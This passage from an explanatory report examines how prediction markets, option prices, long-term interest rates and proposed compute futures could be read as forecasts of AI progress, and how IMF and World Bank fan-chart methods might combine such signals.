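A trader who buys a contract ties up money until it settles or until someone else buys the contract. Suppose the trader believes an event has probability $q$, the contract costs $p$, and the money could earn a yearly return $r$ elsewhere for $T$ years. Buying "yes" beats the alternative on average if $q$ exceeds $p(1+r)^T$. Buying "no", which costs $1-p$, is better if $1-q$ exceeds $(1-p)(1+r)^T$. Neither trade is worthwhile when

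$$\frac{q}{(1+r)^T}\le p\le 1-\frac{1-q}{(1+r)^T}$$

If money earns 5% elsewhere and the market pays no interest, the no-trade band looks like this:

| Trader's belief | One year to settlement | Five years to settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.71 to 0.92 |

Five years before a market resolves, a trader who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening has no reason to correct a price of 0.40 or 0.60. For unlikely events, the range of prices a trader would leave uncorrected extends much further above the trader's own probability than below it, because betting against these events requires a large stake for a small gain.

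Market prices can differ from traders' probabilities enough to badly distort a distribution read from them. Suppose all traders agree on an 80% interval, with a 90% chance of exceeding its lower end and a 10% chance of exceeding its upper end. Contracts on those two outcomes could trade at 0.71 and 0.29 without giving anyone a profitable trade. An analyst who subtracted one price from the other would conclude that the interval held only 42% of the probability.

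Traders can escape the band if they expect to sell early. Someone who pays 45 cents and sells for 50 a year later earns 11%, but only if other traders change their minds in time. If the venue paid 4% interest on open positions, the band around even odds would shrink to about 0.48 to 0.52. Anyone using a long-dated price should therefore check whether the venue pays interest on open positions, not only on idle cash. For a contract that settles in four weeks, the whole band is less than half a cent wide, so interest hardly affects most of the chip contracts. Metaculus has no band because its users don't tie up money.

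### Overpriced long shots

Prices can also be biased when settlement is near. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) describes research published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists. The research found that Kalshi's prices broadly matched how often contracts paid out, but traders paid too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for strong favourites. The pattern appeared in politics, entertainment and economics, and in markets with different trading volumes, so even busy markets can have this bias. Breen, in *Federal Reserve Study Finds Kalshi Markets Rival Traditional Economic Forecast Tools*, also gives the bias as a reason to interpret the prices with care.

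In a set of threshold contracts, this bias widens the range at both ends. Prices of at least $8 and prices below $4 are both long shots, which makes "at least $4" an underpriced favourite. Suppose the correct probabilities in the chip example are 0.95 instead of 0.92 for $4, 0.15 instead of 0.18 for $7, and 0.06 instead of 0.09 for $8. The 80% interval then narrows from $4.09–$7.89 to $4.20–$7.56, while the median stays the same. These corrections are invented, and a forecaster would need the payout record of similar contracts to estimate real ones.

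The bias can create skew if the market lists long shots on only one side. For example, a market on AI benchmark scores might offer many contracts on very high scores and none on low ones. The bias would then affect the upper tail, while the lower tail would come from the analyst's assumptions.

### Disputes over wording

A market price or Metaculus forecast applies to the outcome as the rules define it, which may differ from the outcome a reader cares about. For example, the play-money prediction site Manifold has a market called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* Its creator worried that a rigid system, unable to develop truly new abilities, might still meet the criteria. Traders put the chance that the criteria will turn out too weak at 76%. Only seven people had traded, so the number means little, but the objection is reasonable. If the criteria are too weak, AGI in the ordinary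 sense should arrive later than the Metaculus forecast.

Another play-money market, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, copies Metaculus's criteria and has shown an expected date of 2036, which is later than Metaculus's current median. But an expected date is a mean, and the distribution's long tail of late dates pulls the mean later than the median. The two groups could therefore disagree by much less than the difference between these dates.

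Metaculus can also resolve a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. It gives no scores in either case, so users have little reason to allow for unclear outcomes, such as a system that passes most of an AGI test before the test becomes obsolete.

In a real-money market, someone may be able to influence the settlement or know it in advance. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, asked Kalshi to halt contracts on which words President Trump would say in public, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*. A White House teleprompter operator had made more than $100,000 from bets on Trump's speeches. The CFTC was concerned that settlement depended on one person's conduct, which outsiders may be unable to verify. A contract on whether an AI company will announce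 AGI would have a similar weakness, because the company controls the announcement and its staff may know the date. Its price could accurately forecast the announcement and still reveal little about what the company's AI can do.

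## What can option prices say about AI progress?

Options on shares trade in much deeper markets than contracts on chip rents or AI announcements. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on or by a set date. A put option gives the right to sell at the strike. If the share is at $230 on that date, a call with a strike of $200 is worth $30 and a put with the same strike is worth nothing. Exchanges list options at many strikes for each date. An analyst can combine their prices into a distribution for the share price, including its skew, but it is much harder to turn that distribution into a forecast of AI progress.

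### From call prices to a distribution

Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 how to recover the distribution from call prices. Let $f(S)$ be the probability density of the share price $S$ on the final date, and $F(S)$ the probability of ending at or below $S$. Ignoring interest, the price of a call with strike $K$ is its average payoff:

$$C(K)=\int_K^\infty (S-K)\,f(S)\,dS$$

Raising the strike by one cent cuts the payoff by one cent whenever the share ends above the strike, and makes no difference otherwise. The call therefore becomes cheaper by one cent times the probability of ending above $K$. Differentiating once more gives the density:

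$$\frac{dC}{dK}=-(1-F(K)),\qquad \frac{d^2C}{dK^2}=f(K)$$

The slope of call prices across strikes gives the probability that the asset's price will end above each strike, and their curvature gives the probability density at that strike. To account for interest at a rate $r$ over $T$ years, the analyst first multiplies the call prices by $e^{rT}$.

Suppose calls with strikes of 180, 200 and 220 cost 30, 18 and 10. The call price falls by 12 between the first two strikes, which are 20 apart, and 12/20 gives a 60% chance of ending above about 190, their midpoint. It falls by 8 between the last two, which gives a 40% chance of ending above about 210. Subtracting 40% from 60%, as with threshold contracts, gives about a 20% chance of ending between 190 and 210.

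A trader can also bet on that 20% chance directly. Buying one 180 call and one 220 call and selling two 200 calls costs 30 + 10 − 36 = 4. The package pays 20 if the share ends at exactly 200, less if it ends further away, and nothing below 180 or above 220. Dividing the price of 4 by the maximum payoff of 20 again gives 20%.

The result is sensitive to small pricing errors. If the middle call cost 18.50 instead of 18, the probability near 200 would be 15%, and at 17.50 it would be 25%. Analysts therefore smooth the prices before measuring their curvature. *Forecasting with Option Implied Information* (Christoffersen, Jacobs and Chang, 2011) describes how researchers fit a smooth curve through the traded strikes and extend it beyond the last one. The far tails of the distribution therefore come from the analyst's choice of curve, as they did above the highest threshold contract.

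### Why the result differs from investors' beliefs

The distribution that comes out of this calculation is the risk-neutral distribution, which mixes the probability of each outcome with the value of money in that outcome. Investors pay extra for an option that pays in a crash, because they expect to need the money more. In this invented example their beliefs are symmetric:

| Share index | Believed probability | Value of an extra dollar | Risk-neutral probability |
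|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 30% | 10% | 2 | 19% |
| Hardly changes | 80% | 1 | 76% |
| Rises 30% | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |

The last column multiplies the previous two and rescales the results to total 100%. A forecaster who mistook it for investors' beliefs would conclude that they thought a crash four times as likely as a boom. Recovering those beliefs requires an assumption about how much a dollar is worth in each outcome, which can't be determined from option prices alone.

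Even so, option prices are useful for estimating the width of a range. Christoffersen and colleagues report a comparison of one-month forecasts of how much prices would fluctuate. For the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, option prices explained 62.1% of the variation between 1990 and 2002, and the best model based on past returns explained 61.9%. For the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, the figures were 40.7% and 26.9%.

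### The volatility-skew measure

Traders usually summarise skew without calculating the full distribution. They start from the Black–Scholes formula, which gives the price of a call if the logarithm of the share price follows a bell curve:

$$C=S\,\Phi(d)-Ke^{-rT}\,\Phi(d-\sigma\sqrt T),\qquad d=\frac{\ln(S/K)+(r+\tfrac12\sigma^2)T}{\sigma\sqrt T}$$

Here $S$ is today's share price, $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and $\sigma$ is the volatility, the yearly standard deviation of the share's returns. Every input except $\sigma$ is known, so an analyst can find the $\sigma$ that reproduces an option's market price, which is called the option's implied volatility. If the bell curve were right, all strikes would have the same implied volatility. Higher implied volatility at high strikes means the market is pricing in a fatter upper tail.

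An option's delta is the amount its price changes when the share price rises by one dollar. For a call, delta is $\Phi(d)$, and for a put it is $\Phi(d)-1$. A 25-delta call gains 25 cents, so its strike is some way above the current price. A 25-delta put loses 25 cents, and its strike is some way below. A 50-delta option has a strike near the current price. The volatility-skew measure compares the implied volatilities of the three:

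$$\text{skew}=\frac{\sigma_{25\Delta\ \text{call}}-\sigma_{25\Delta\ \text{put}}}{\sigma_{50\Delta}}$$

If the call has an implied volatility of 39%, the put 43% and the 50-delta option 40%, the skew is (39 − 43) / 40 = −0.10, which means that protection against a fall is relatively expensive. Dividing by the 50-delta volatility allows skews to be compared between more and less volatile shares.

An option's delta only approximates the probability that it will pay off, though people often read it as that probability. For three-month options on a $200 share, with an implied volatility of 40% at every strike and no interest, the 25-delta call has a strike of about $234 and the 25-delta put has a strike of about $178. The risk-neutral probability that the share ends above $234 is 19%, and the probability that it ends below $178 is 32%.

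A range can also be asymmetric in dollars when this measure of skew is zero. In the same example, the 80% interval runs from $152 to $253 around a median of $196, so it extends $44 below the median and $57 above. Like the ratio test for AI timelines, the measure shows only the skew that remains on a log scale.

### What trades, and a reading from April 2026

Investors can buy options on Nvidia, on funds that hold many semiconductor companies, and on the S&P 500. Options on a semiconductor fund depend less on one company's results, but they also reflect demand for phones and cars. Options on single shares seldom run for more than about three years, while some on the S&P 500 run for five or six. The index options also suit the Breeden–Litzenberger method better because owners can exercise them only on the final date. Owners of Nvidia options can exercise them earlier, so an analyst first has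 to estimate the value of that right and subtract it from the option's price.

Options on share indexes normally skew downward. Christoffersen and colleagues show that in October 2009, the implied volatility of S&P 500 options fell steadily as the strike price rose, a pattern traders call the smirk. Part of the smirk is the premium investors pay for insurance against a crash.

*SPX® Options Positioning Reverses as FOMO Sets In* (Xu, 2026), a note from the options exchange Cboe, reported an unusual shift on 20 April. The skew of one-month S&P 500 calls, a measure of demand for bets on a rise, had jumped from near its lowest level in a year to its 90th percentile, while put skew had fallen to its 15th percentile. Compared with the past, investors were paying a lot for bets on a rise and little for protection against a fall.

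AI is only one possible explanation for this shift. Xu saw investors returning to AI shares before company results, and an index of very large technology companies had risen 22% since March. But the shift also came as investors grew hopeful about a peace deal between the US and Iran. Individual investors made up over 80% of trading in options on the technology index, and 32% of that trading in April was in options that expired the same day, whose prices don't reflect expectations about AI next year.

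Long-dated S&P 500 calls are closer to a bet on transformative AI, and some people who expect rapid progress buy them for that reason. Under the Black–Scholes formula, again ignoring interest and dividends, the risk-neutral chance that the index at least doubles in five years is 1.3% at an implied volatility of 15%, 3.8% at 20% and 6.4% at 25%. Someone who thinks AI gives a 20% chance of doubling would find the calls cheap at all three volatilities. The low price doesn't prove that other investors disagree about the technology, because they may disagree only about its effect on share prices.

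### Why share prices are a poor guide to AI progress

Nvidia's share price depends on its profits, which can move differently from AI capabilities. Progress could be fast while rivals win Nvidia's customers, or while better algorithms reduce the number of chips each system needs. Conversely, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Pricing Transformative AI* that AI companies could become very profitable by doing people's work slightly more cheaply, with little effect on economic growth.

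In an appendix on financial markets, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts that artificial general intelligence would raise the value of companies that own or supply it and lower the value of companies it can replace. A broad index like the S&P 500 contains both kinds, so the gains and losses would partly cancel, making the index a less clear signal of AI progress.

Even if share prices rose with AI progress, option prices would understate the chance of an extreme boom, because an extra dollar would matter less to people who had become very rich. Economists often assume that if consumption grows by a factor $G$, the value of an extra dollar falls by a factor $G^\eta$, where $\eta$ is usually between about 1 and 4. If investors believe there is a 10% chance that everyone becomes ten times richer, and otherwise expect no change, the probability of the boom implied by option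 prices (the risk-neutral probability) is 1.1% when $\eta$ is 1 and 0.1% when $\eta$ is 2.

Faster growth also raises interest rates, for reasons explained below, and higher rates reduce what future profits are worth today. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this effect could outweigh the higher profits. In a simple model where dividends grow at the same rate $g$ as the economy and people discount the future at a rate $\rho$, the price of a share for each dollar of dividends is

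$$\frac{P}{D}=\frac{1}{\rho+(\eta-1)g}$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 3% and investors raise their growth forecast from 2% to 5%. If $\eta$ is 2, the price falls from 20 times dividends to 12.5. If $\eta$ is 1, it stays at 33 times. If $\eta$ is 0.5, it rises from 50 times to 200. The same good news about AI can therefore lower share prices, leave them unchanged or raise them, depending on $\eta$.

A put pays when shares collapse, but nobody could collect on it after human extinction, so the distribution implied by option prices leaves that outcome out. Andrews and Farboodi use "doom" for extinction and "bliss" for growth so extreme that scarcity ends, and in their model financial assets stop mattering after either one. The price of a risky asset relative to a safe one therefore depends only on what happens if neither occurs. The Breeden–Litzenberger method uses these relative prices, so it could give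 a forecaster a narrow range for 2029 even if investors gave substantial probability to both extremes.

Forecasters can learn something about long-term AI progress even from short-dated options. A three-year option won't pay out on AI that arrives in 2035, but the share price in 2029 will reflect what investors then expect of 2035. The option's price can therefore reflect the chance that important news arrives within three years. It still can't show whether investors expect the AI in 2035 or 2045, because the same rise in the share price could come from a small profit soon or a large one later.

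### The interest-rate argument

Chow and colleagues think long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) are a better signal. They argue that expecting either a good or a bad outcome from AI raises these rates, whereas the two outcomes push share prices in opposite directions. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to be dead by then also have less reason to save. Both expectations reduce the supply of savings, so borrowers must offer a higher rate.

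The textbook version is the Ramsey rule:

$$r=\rho+\delta+\eta g$$

where $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction and $g$ is the growth of consumption. With $\rho$ at 1% and $\eta$ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk give a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the level at which Chow and colleagues define AI as transformative, would give 31%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction with ordinary growth would give 13%.

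Chow and colleagues tested the link between economic growth and real interest rates with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so investors don't have to guess inflation. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by higher growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They describe this evidence as suggestive, because the periods overlap and the countries' economies move together. They then used surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries and shocks to growth expectations from new patents, and again found that higher expected growth raised real rates. All of this evidence comes from economies growing at ordinary speeds, so applying it to 30% growth is a large extrapolation.

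Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a post, where they observed that real interest rates for 30 to 50 years ahead were low. They wrote that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

How low a probability does a low rate imply? In Andrews and Farboodi's model, a bond is worthless if doom or bliss arrives before it pays. If that has a probability $P$ over $h$ years, lenders need an extra yearly return of

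$$x=\frac{-\ln(1-P)}{h}$$

| Chance of doom or bliss before the bond pays | Extra rate, 10-year bond | Extra rate, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

Low rates are strong evidence that investors don't consider such an outcome likely within ten years, but weak evidence against a 10% chance within 30 years, because a 0.4-point difference is easy to miss among ordinary interest rate movements.

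A forecaster could also use the formula in reverse, taking bonds of many maturities, calculating the probability of arrival before each date, $1-e^{-xh}$, and building a full distribution of arrival dates. This requires knowing what interest rates would have been without AI. Underestimating those rates by one percentage point would create a false 26% chance of doom or bliss within 30 years. Economists disagree by at least that much about what long-term rates should be, so the method may detect a large change in expectations but can't supply a usable 10% or 90% quantile.

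### What happened to bonds when new models came out

Looking at changes in interest rates avoids the need to know their normal level. Andrews and Farboodi studied 15 release events in 2023 and 2024 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and were still down 15 trading days after the release. Long-term rates should have risen if investors had learned that transformative AI was closer. Yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds moved in much the same way as those on government bonds. The fall began before the releases, possibly because some outside experts had early access.

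In their model, a fall of this size means the average release lowered the yearly probability of doom or bliss by 0.132 percentage points, or expected yearly growth by 0.132 percentage points divided by $\eta$, or some of both. Changes in uncertainty about growth didn't seem to explain the fall. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that the releases made investors more pessimistic about growth, less worried about extinction, or both.

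The size of the effect is hard to believe. If the estimate is right, 15 releases cut investors' yearly probability of doom or bliss by about 2 percentage points. Investors must then have started with a probability of at least 2% a year, or 45% over 30 years. If the whole effect came from growth and $\eta$ is 1, the releases lowered expected yearly growth by 2 percentage points, which is about the normal growth rate of a rich country.

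The event windows also overlap. Each covers about 30 trading days, so 15 separate windows would fill nearly all of the roughly 500 trading days in two years, and three of the releases came in December 2024. A few large rate movements caused by inflation news could therefore affect several events at once. Andrews and Farboodi allow for unrelated news by comparing the releases with other possible dates, but their result is statistically significant only if release dates are as good as random. It would be reasonable to wait for a test on later models before drawing conclusions about investors' timelines.

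Another difficulty is that doom and bliss have identical effects on bond prices, so a forecaster who saw rates jump wouldn't know whether to expect abundance or extinction, no matter how much data they had. Andrews and Farboodi hope to use risky assets to separate beliefs about ordinary growth from beliefs about the two extremes, but this wouldn't separate the extremes from each other.

### Could transformative AI lower interest rates?

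The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person who receives all of the growth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) instead models households that compete for wealth. In the model, AI takes over work, and how much of the automated labour each household controls depends on its wealth when the AI is invented. Even moderate competition raised interest rates substantially before AI arrived, which supports using rates as a signal.

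Maresca's next paper found the opposite. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in his new model rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, so a forecaster watching the bond market would see almost no sign of the faster growth.

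Interest rates can be low even when average income is growing. Suppose average income will double over ten years and $\eta$ is 2. If everyone's income doubles, an extra dollar in ten years is worth a quarter of a dollar now, and the interest rate is about 14% a year before allowing for impatience. Suppose instead that half of all households will lose half their income to automation, the other half will earn 3.5 times as much, and nobody knows which group they will be in. Average income still doubles, but an extra dollar in ten years would be worth four of today's dollars to those who lose income and much less than one to everyone else, or about two on average. People would save as much as they could, and the rate would be about −7%.

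The direction of the signal therefore depends on who people expect to benefit from AI and whether they can insure against losing out. This seems a more serious problem for the interest-rate argument than market inefficiency, because rates could be low just before rapid growth even if investors were perfectly informed.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a related objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only made today's goods cheaper, people would soon have enough of them and lose interest in saving. If AI let people buy something new and very valuable, such as an extra 30 years of healthy life, they might save more to afford it. Chow and colleagues consider models with new goods, but nobody has data on goods that don't exist yet.

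The extinction part of the argument depends on people saving less when they expect to die. A person could instead reason that debts matter only if humanity survives, and plan for that case. Chow and colleagues respond by reviewing studies that link mortality risk to saving, but those studies can't show how people would respond to a danger that most of them have never seriously considered.

### A market for computing power

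Contracts on computing power avoid some of these steps because their payouts depend on something AI developers use. Apart from small prediction markets on chip rental prices, most of these contracts have so far only been planned.

On 11 August 2026, CME Group (2026), which runs several of the largest US futures exchanges, announced futures contracts on the hourly rent of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. These contracts fix a price today for a later date, and the two sides settle any difference from the actual price in cash. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets each contract at 730 hours of one chip, or about a month, so a B200 contract would have been worth about $3,100 at the June price of $4.22 an hour. CME planned to start trading on 5 October with a contract for each of the next 36 months, which would have given a public price for each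 month up to September 2029.

Eight days later the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, opened a consultation, with comments due by 20 October, according to Baker Botts' *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives* (2026). In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC accepted that futures could reveal what traders expect of AI demand, but doubted that computing power was standardised enough to support them. Buyers and sellers agree most prices in private, prices vary widely between providers, regions and types of contract, and a few dominant companies might be able to influence an index. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* explains that a buyer's hedge can fail if the index doesn't follow the rent of the capacity they use.

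CME missed its date for GPU futures, and Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that it would not have approval by early October. Bautzer reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already questioned the long review when Kalshi was offering a similar product. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the consultation drew more than 100 responses. Srinivasan (2026) reported in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* that two other exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were also still seeking approval in mid-November.

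The first compute futures on a regulated venue came from Europe. On 3 December, Perpetuals.com announced in *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (2026) that a platform regulated in Cyprus had listed contracts for professional traders. *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026) describes four quarterly contracts, on the H100, H200, B200 and B300. Neither announcement gives trading volume, so it is too early to treat the prices as a forecast. According to the first announcement, the CFTC's review of CME's contracts will end on 8 January 2027.

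Like Kalshi's forward curves, even a busy futures market would give only one number for each month, roughly the risk-neutral mean. Christoffersen and colleagues leave futures out of their survey for this reason. Options on chip rents could supply a range, but CME's plan didn't include them.

One such option exists. In November, Bulusu (2026), in *Hyperbolic executes first customised OTC option to hedge Nvidia B200 GPU rental*, reported a private deal in which Hyperbolic, a company that trades computing capacity, protected $5 million of rental revenue. An affiliate of Architect arranged the deal, and Luxor Technology took the other side. Hyperbolic presumably wanted protection against falling rents, which would make the option a put. If the strike and price were public, they would give only one point on the distribution of B200 rents, whereas the calculation at the start of this section needed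 three strikes to find the probability in a single range.

### Why a rental price measures scarcity

A chip's rent rises when demand grows faster than supply, so it shows how scarce computing power is and not how much of it people are using. Suppose that a 1% rise in rents cuts demand by 1% and increases supply by 0.5%. Four different events would then have these effects:

| Event | Rent | Computing power in use |
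|---|---|---|
| Demand at each price rises 30% | +19% | +9% |
| Supply at each price falls 23% | +19% | −16% |
| Demand and supply both double | no change | +100% |
| Supply alone doubles | −37% | +59% |

The first two events cause the same rise in rents, but only one increases the computing power available for AI. The two largest increases in use come with flat or falling rents. A trader who expects a huge build-out of data centres might therefore bet on lower rents, and a forecaster could mistake the resulting price for pessimism about AI.

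To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs separate data on how many chips are running, but those data are poor. The CFTC cites an estimate that the computing services from all AI chips installed at the end of 2025 are worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. That range spans a factor of three even before anyone forecasts future changes.

Contracts on a named chip also become less informative as the chip ages. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, so a contract for September 2029 would reflect the rent of a seven-year-old design. Newer chips could push that rent towards the cost of electricity while total computing power grew many times over. Capability can also change while rents and the number of chips stay the same, because a better algorithm gets more from each hour of computing. Such an algorithm lowers rents if developers rent fewer chips as a result, but raises them if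 cheaper AI attracts enough new customers.

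## How can the sources be combined when there is no liquid market?

Like AI progress, world economic growth has no liquid market. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank still draw skewed fan charts for it, taking the width and skew from options and surveys on related quantities such as share prices and oil. Their method is probably the most complete one for a forecaster who has only indirect prices.

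### How the IMF and the World Bank do it

The IMF has published a fan chart for global growth since 2006. Its central forecast comes from many models and the judgement of the economists who follow each country, so no single model can supply a range. Kannan and Elekdag (2009), in *Incorporating Market Information into the Construction of the Fan Chart*, proposed a simple way to build the range from market information. The IMF's *Global Prospects and Policies* (2009) describes how staff applied the method in April 2009.

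Staff chose four risk factors: US share prices, oil prices, inflation and the term spread, which is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates and tends to shrink before recessions. They needed a distribution of possible values for each factor over the next year. They calculated the distribution for share prices from option prices, and based those for inflation and the term spread on the range of opinion among professional forecasters. They also tried option prices for oil, but some of the resulting distributions had peculiar shapes, so they used surveyed forecasts instead.

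Staff based the fan's width on how much forecasters disagreed about growth itself. In early 2009 that disagreement was far above its ten-year average, so they raised the fan's standard deviation by about 80%. For the skew, they weighted each factor by their estimate of how strongly global growth responds to it.

At the World Bank, Ohnsorge, Stocker and Some (2016), in *Quantifying Uncertainties in Global Growth Forecasts*, dropped inflation and let the weights change with the forecast horizon $h$. Their first formula scales the variance of past forecast errors, $\sigma^2_{hist}$, up or down:

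$$\sigma^2(h)=\varphi(h)\,\sigma^2_{hist}(h),\qquad \varphi(h)=\beta_\varepsilon(h)+\sum_j \beta_j(h)\,\frac{\sigma_j^2(h)}{\sigma_{j,hist}^2(h)}$$

Each fraction compares a factor's current variance with its historical variance. The weight $\beta_j$ is the factor's share of the uncertainty about growth, $\beta_\varepsilon$ is the share that none of the factors explains, and all the weights add up to one. If every factor is as uncertain as usual, $\varphi$ is 1 and the fan keeps its historical width. The second formula adds up the factors' skews $\gamma_j$, with different weights:

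$$\gamma(h)=\sum_j \alpha_j(h)\,\gamma_j(h)$$

The variance and the skew then determine a two-piece normal curve around the central forecast.

To estimate the weights, Ohnsorge and colleagues fitted a vector autoregression, a set of regressions that predict each variable from recent values of all of them, to quarterly data from 1991 to 2015. The weight $\beta_j$ is the share of the variance in growth forecast errors that comes from surprises in factor $j$. The weight $\alpha_j$ measures how far growth has moved $h$ quarters after such a surprise. These are the results for two horizons:

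| Factor | Width weight, 6 months | Width weight, 24 months | Skew weight, 6 months | Skew weight, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share prices | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Term spread | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Oil price | 0.01 | 0.42 | −0.06 | −0.82 |
| Everything else | 0.73 | 0.30 | – | – |

If the variance of all three factors doubled, $\varphi$ would be 1.27 at six months, making the fan 13% wider, and about 1.7 at 24 months, making it 30% wider. Most short-run errors in growth forecasts are unrelated to shares, interest rates or oil, so turmoil in those markets has little effect on the fan's width at short horizons.

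The skews need an adjustment before they go into the second formula. Options on US shares normally skew downward, and did so throughout 2006 to 2016, so using their skews directly would have tilted every growth forecast downward. Ohnsorge and colleagues therefore subtracted each skew's long-run average from it. For example, a share-price skew of −1.2 against an average of −1.0 counts as −0.2, and at 24 months it adds about −0.09 to the total. The drawback is that the forecast leaves out any risk that has always been on the same side.

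The World Bank's chart ended in 2017. Ohnsorge and colleagues wanted to extend it into 2018, but they had no reliable prices from liquid options that far ahead.

### Trying the recipe on AI

Sarma and colleagues' review of AGI forecasting covers surveys, forecasting platforms, compute models, trend extrapolation and technology companies' investment plans. None of the forecasts it describes gets its width and skew from weighted risk factors in this way.

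An invented case shows what one would involve. As in the earlier fan-chart example, the time horizon today is 3 hours, the most likely growth over the next year is three doublings, and past errors have a standard deviation of one doubling. The forecaster uses two risk factors. Disagreement among surveyed experts has a weight of 0.3, and its variance is now 1.5 times its normal level. Chip rental prices have a weight of 0.2 and twice their normal variance. The remaining 0.5 is unexplained:

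$$\varphi=0.5+0.3\times1.5+0.2\times2=1.35$$

The standard deviation grows with the square root of $\varphi$, so the fan becomes 16% wider.

For the skew, suppose the experts' balance of risks is +0.40 doublings, compared with an average of +0.15 in earlier surveys. Only the difference of 0.25 is used, and with a weight of 0.8 it adds 0.20. Suppose also that the balance of risks for chip rents is 0.20 above its average. If higher rents signal faster AI progress, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.10, and the total is +0.30 doublings. If they signal a shortage that will slow progress, the weight is −0.5 and the total is +0.10.

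| Stage of the calculation | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past errors only | 9.9 hours | 24 hours | 58 hours |
| Widened by φ | 8.5 hours | 24 hours | 67 hours |
| Skewed, higher rents mean faster progress | 11 hours | 28 hours | 86 hours |
| Skewed, higher rents mean slower progress | 9.3 hours | 25 hours | 73 hours |

The arithmetic is easy to copy, but each input is much weaker for AI than for world growth.

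**Past errors.** The historical variance matters most, and AI forecasters know least about it. If a forecaster measures it from five past errors that are independent and follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured one. The upper end in the first row of the table could then lie anywhere between about 42 and 210 hours, whereas changing $\varphi$ moved it only from 58 to 67. A standard correction for having only five errors is to put the ends of the 80% interval 1.48 standard deviations from the centre instead of 1.28. This widens the interval by 15%, about as much as changing $\varphi$ did.

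The errors used to set the fan's width at each horizon also have to come from forecasts made that far ahead. In the IMF's *Risks to the Global Outlook* (2015), the April fan was wider than the one from the previous October, partly because it was published further from the end of the years it covered. AI forecasters who pool six-month and two-year errors to get a larger sample will make the near end of the fan too wide and the far end too narrow.

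**Survey disagreement.** Disagreement among experts made up only about half of the total variance in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If that share stays constant, it doesn't affect $\varphi$, which uses only the ratio of current to normal disagreement. Determining the normal level is harder, because the panel began only in 2025.

If forecasters use chip prices as the World Bank uses oil prices, they can't be sure whether the weight should be positive or negative. The World Bank's negative weight on oil depends on the assumption that supply drives most changes in the oil price, so that a higher price means scarcer oil and slower growth. A higher chip price can reflect either strong demand or a shortage. Forecasters would also have to measure the skew from an average taken over a short and unusual period of rapid investment.

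Chip contracts also mostly settle within weeks. A forecaster following the World Bank's rule would end the fan at the last liquid contract, making it nearly useless for AI. As a compromise, the forecaster can treat chip prices as neutral beyond that contract, with a variance ratio of 1 and no skew. In the example, $\varphi$ then falls to 1.15 and the fan is 7% wider than its historical width.

Too little data exists on AI time horizons to estimate the weights for combining the sources. The World Bank's regressions each used 99 quarters of data to estimate nine coefficients, but only seven yearly growth rates are available for time horizons. With seven observations, two factors unrelated to AI progress will on average appear to explain a third of its variance. With 99 independent observations, three unrelated factors would appear to explain about 3%.

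AI forecasters therefore have to choose the weights themselves. A poor choice has a limited effect on the width. Because $\varphi$ is a weighted average of 1, 1.5 and 2, it always lies between 1 and 2, so the fan can be at most 41% wider than its historical width. The skew has no such limit, because its weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one.

### Surveys in place of prices

When there is no market, the smallest change to the recipe is to use surveys for every factor. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) did something close to this for the country's economic growth in *An Approach for Assessing Uncertainty and the Balance of Risks* (2010). The PBO based the width of the range on the past accuracy of a finance ministry survey of private forecasters, and the balance of risks on private-sector forecasts of outside influences, including US economic and financial conditions.

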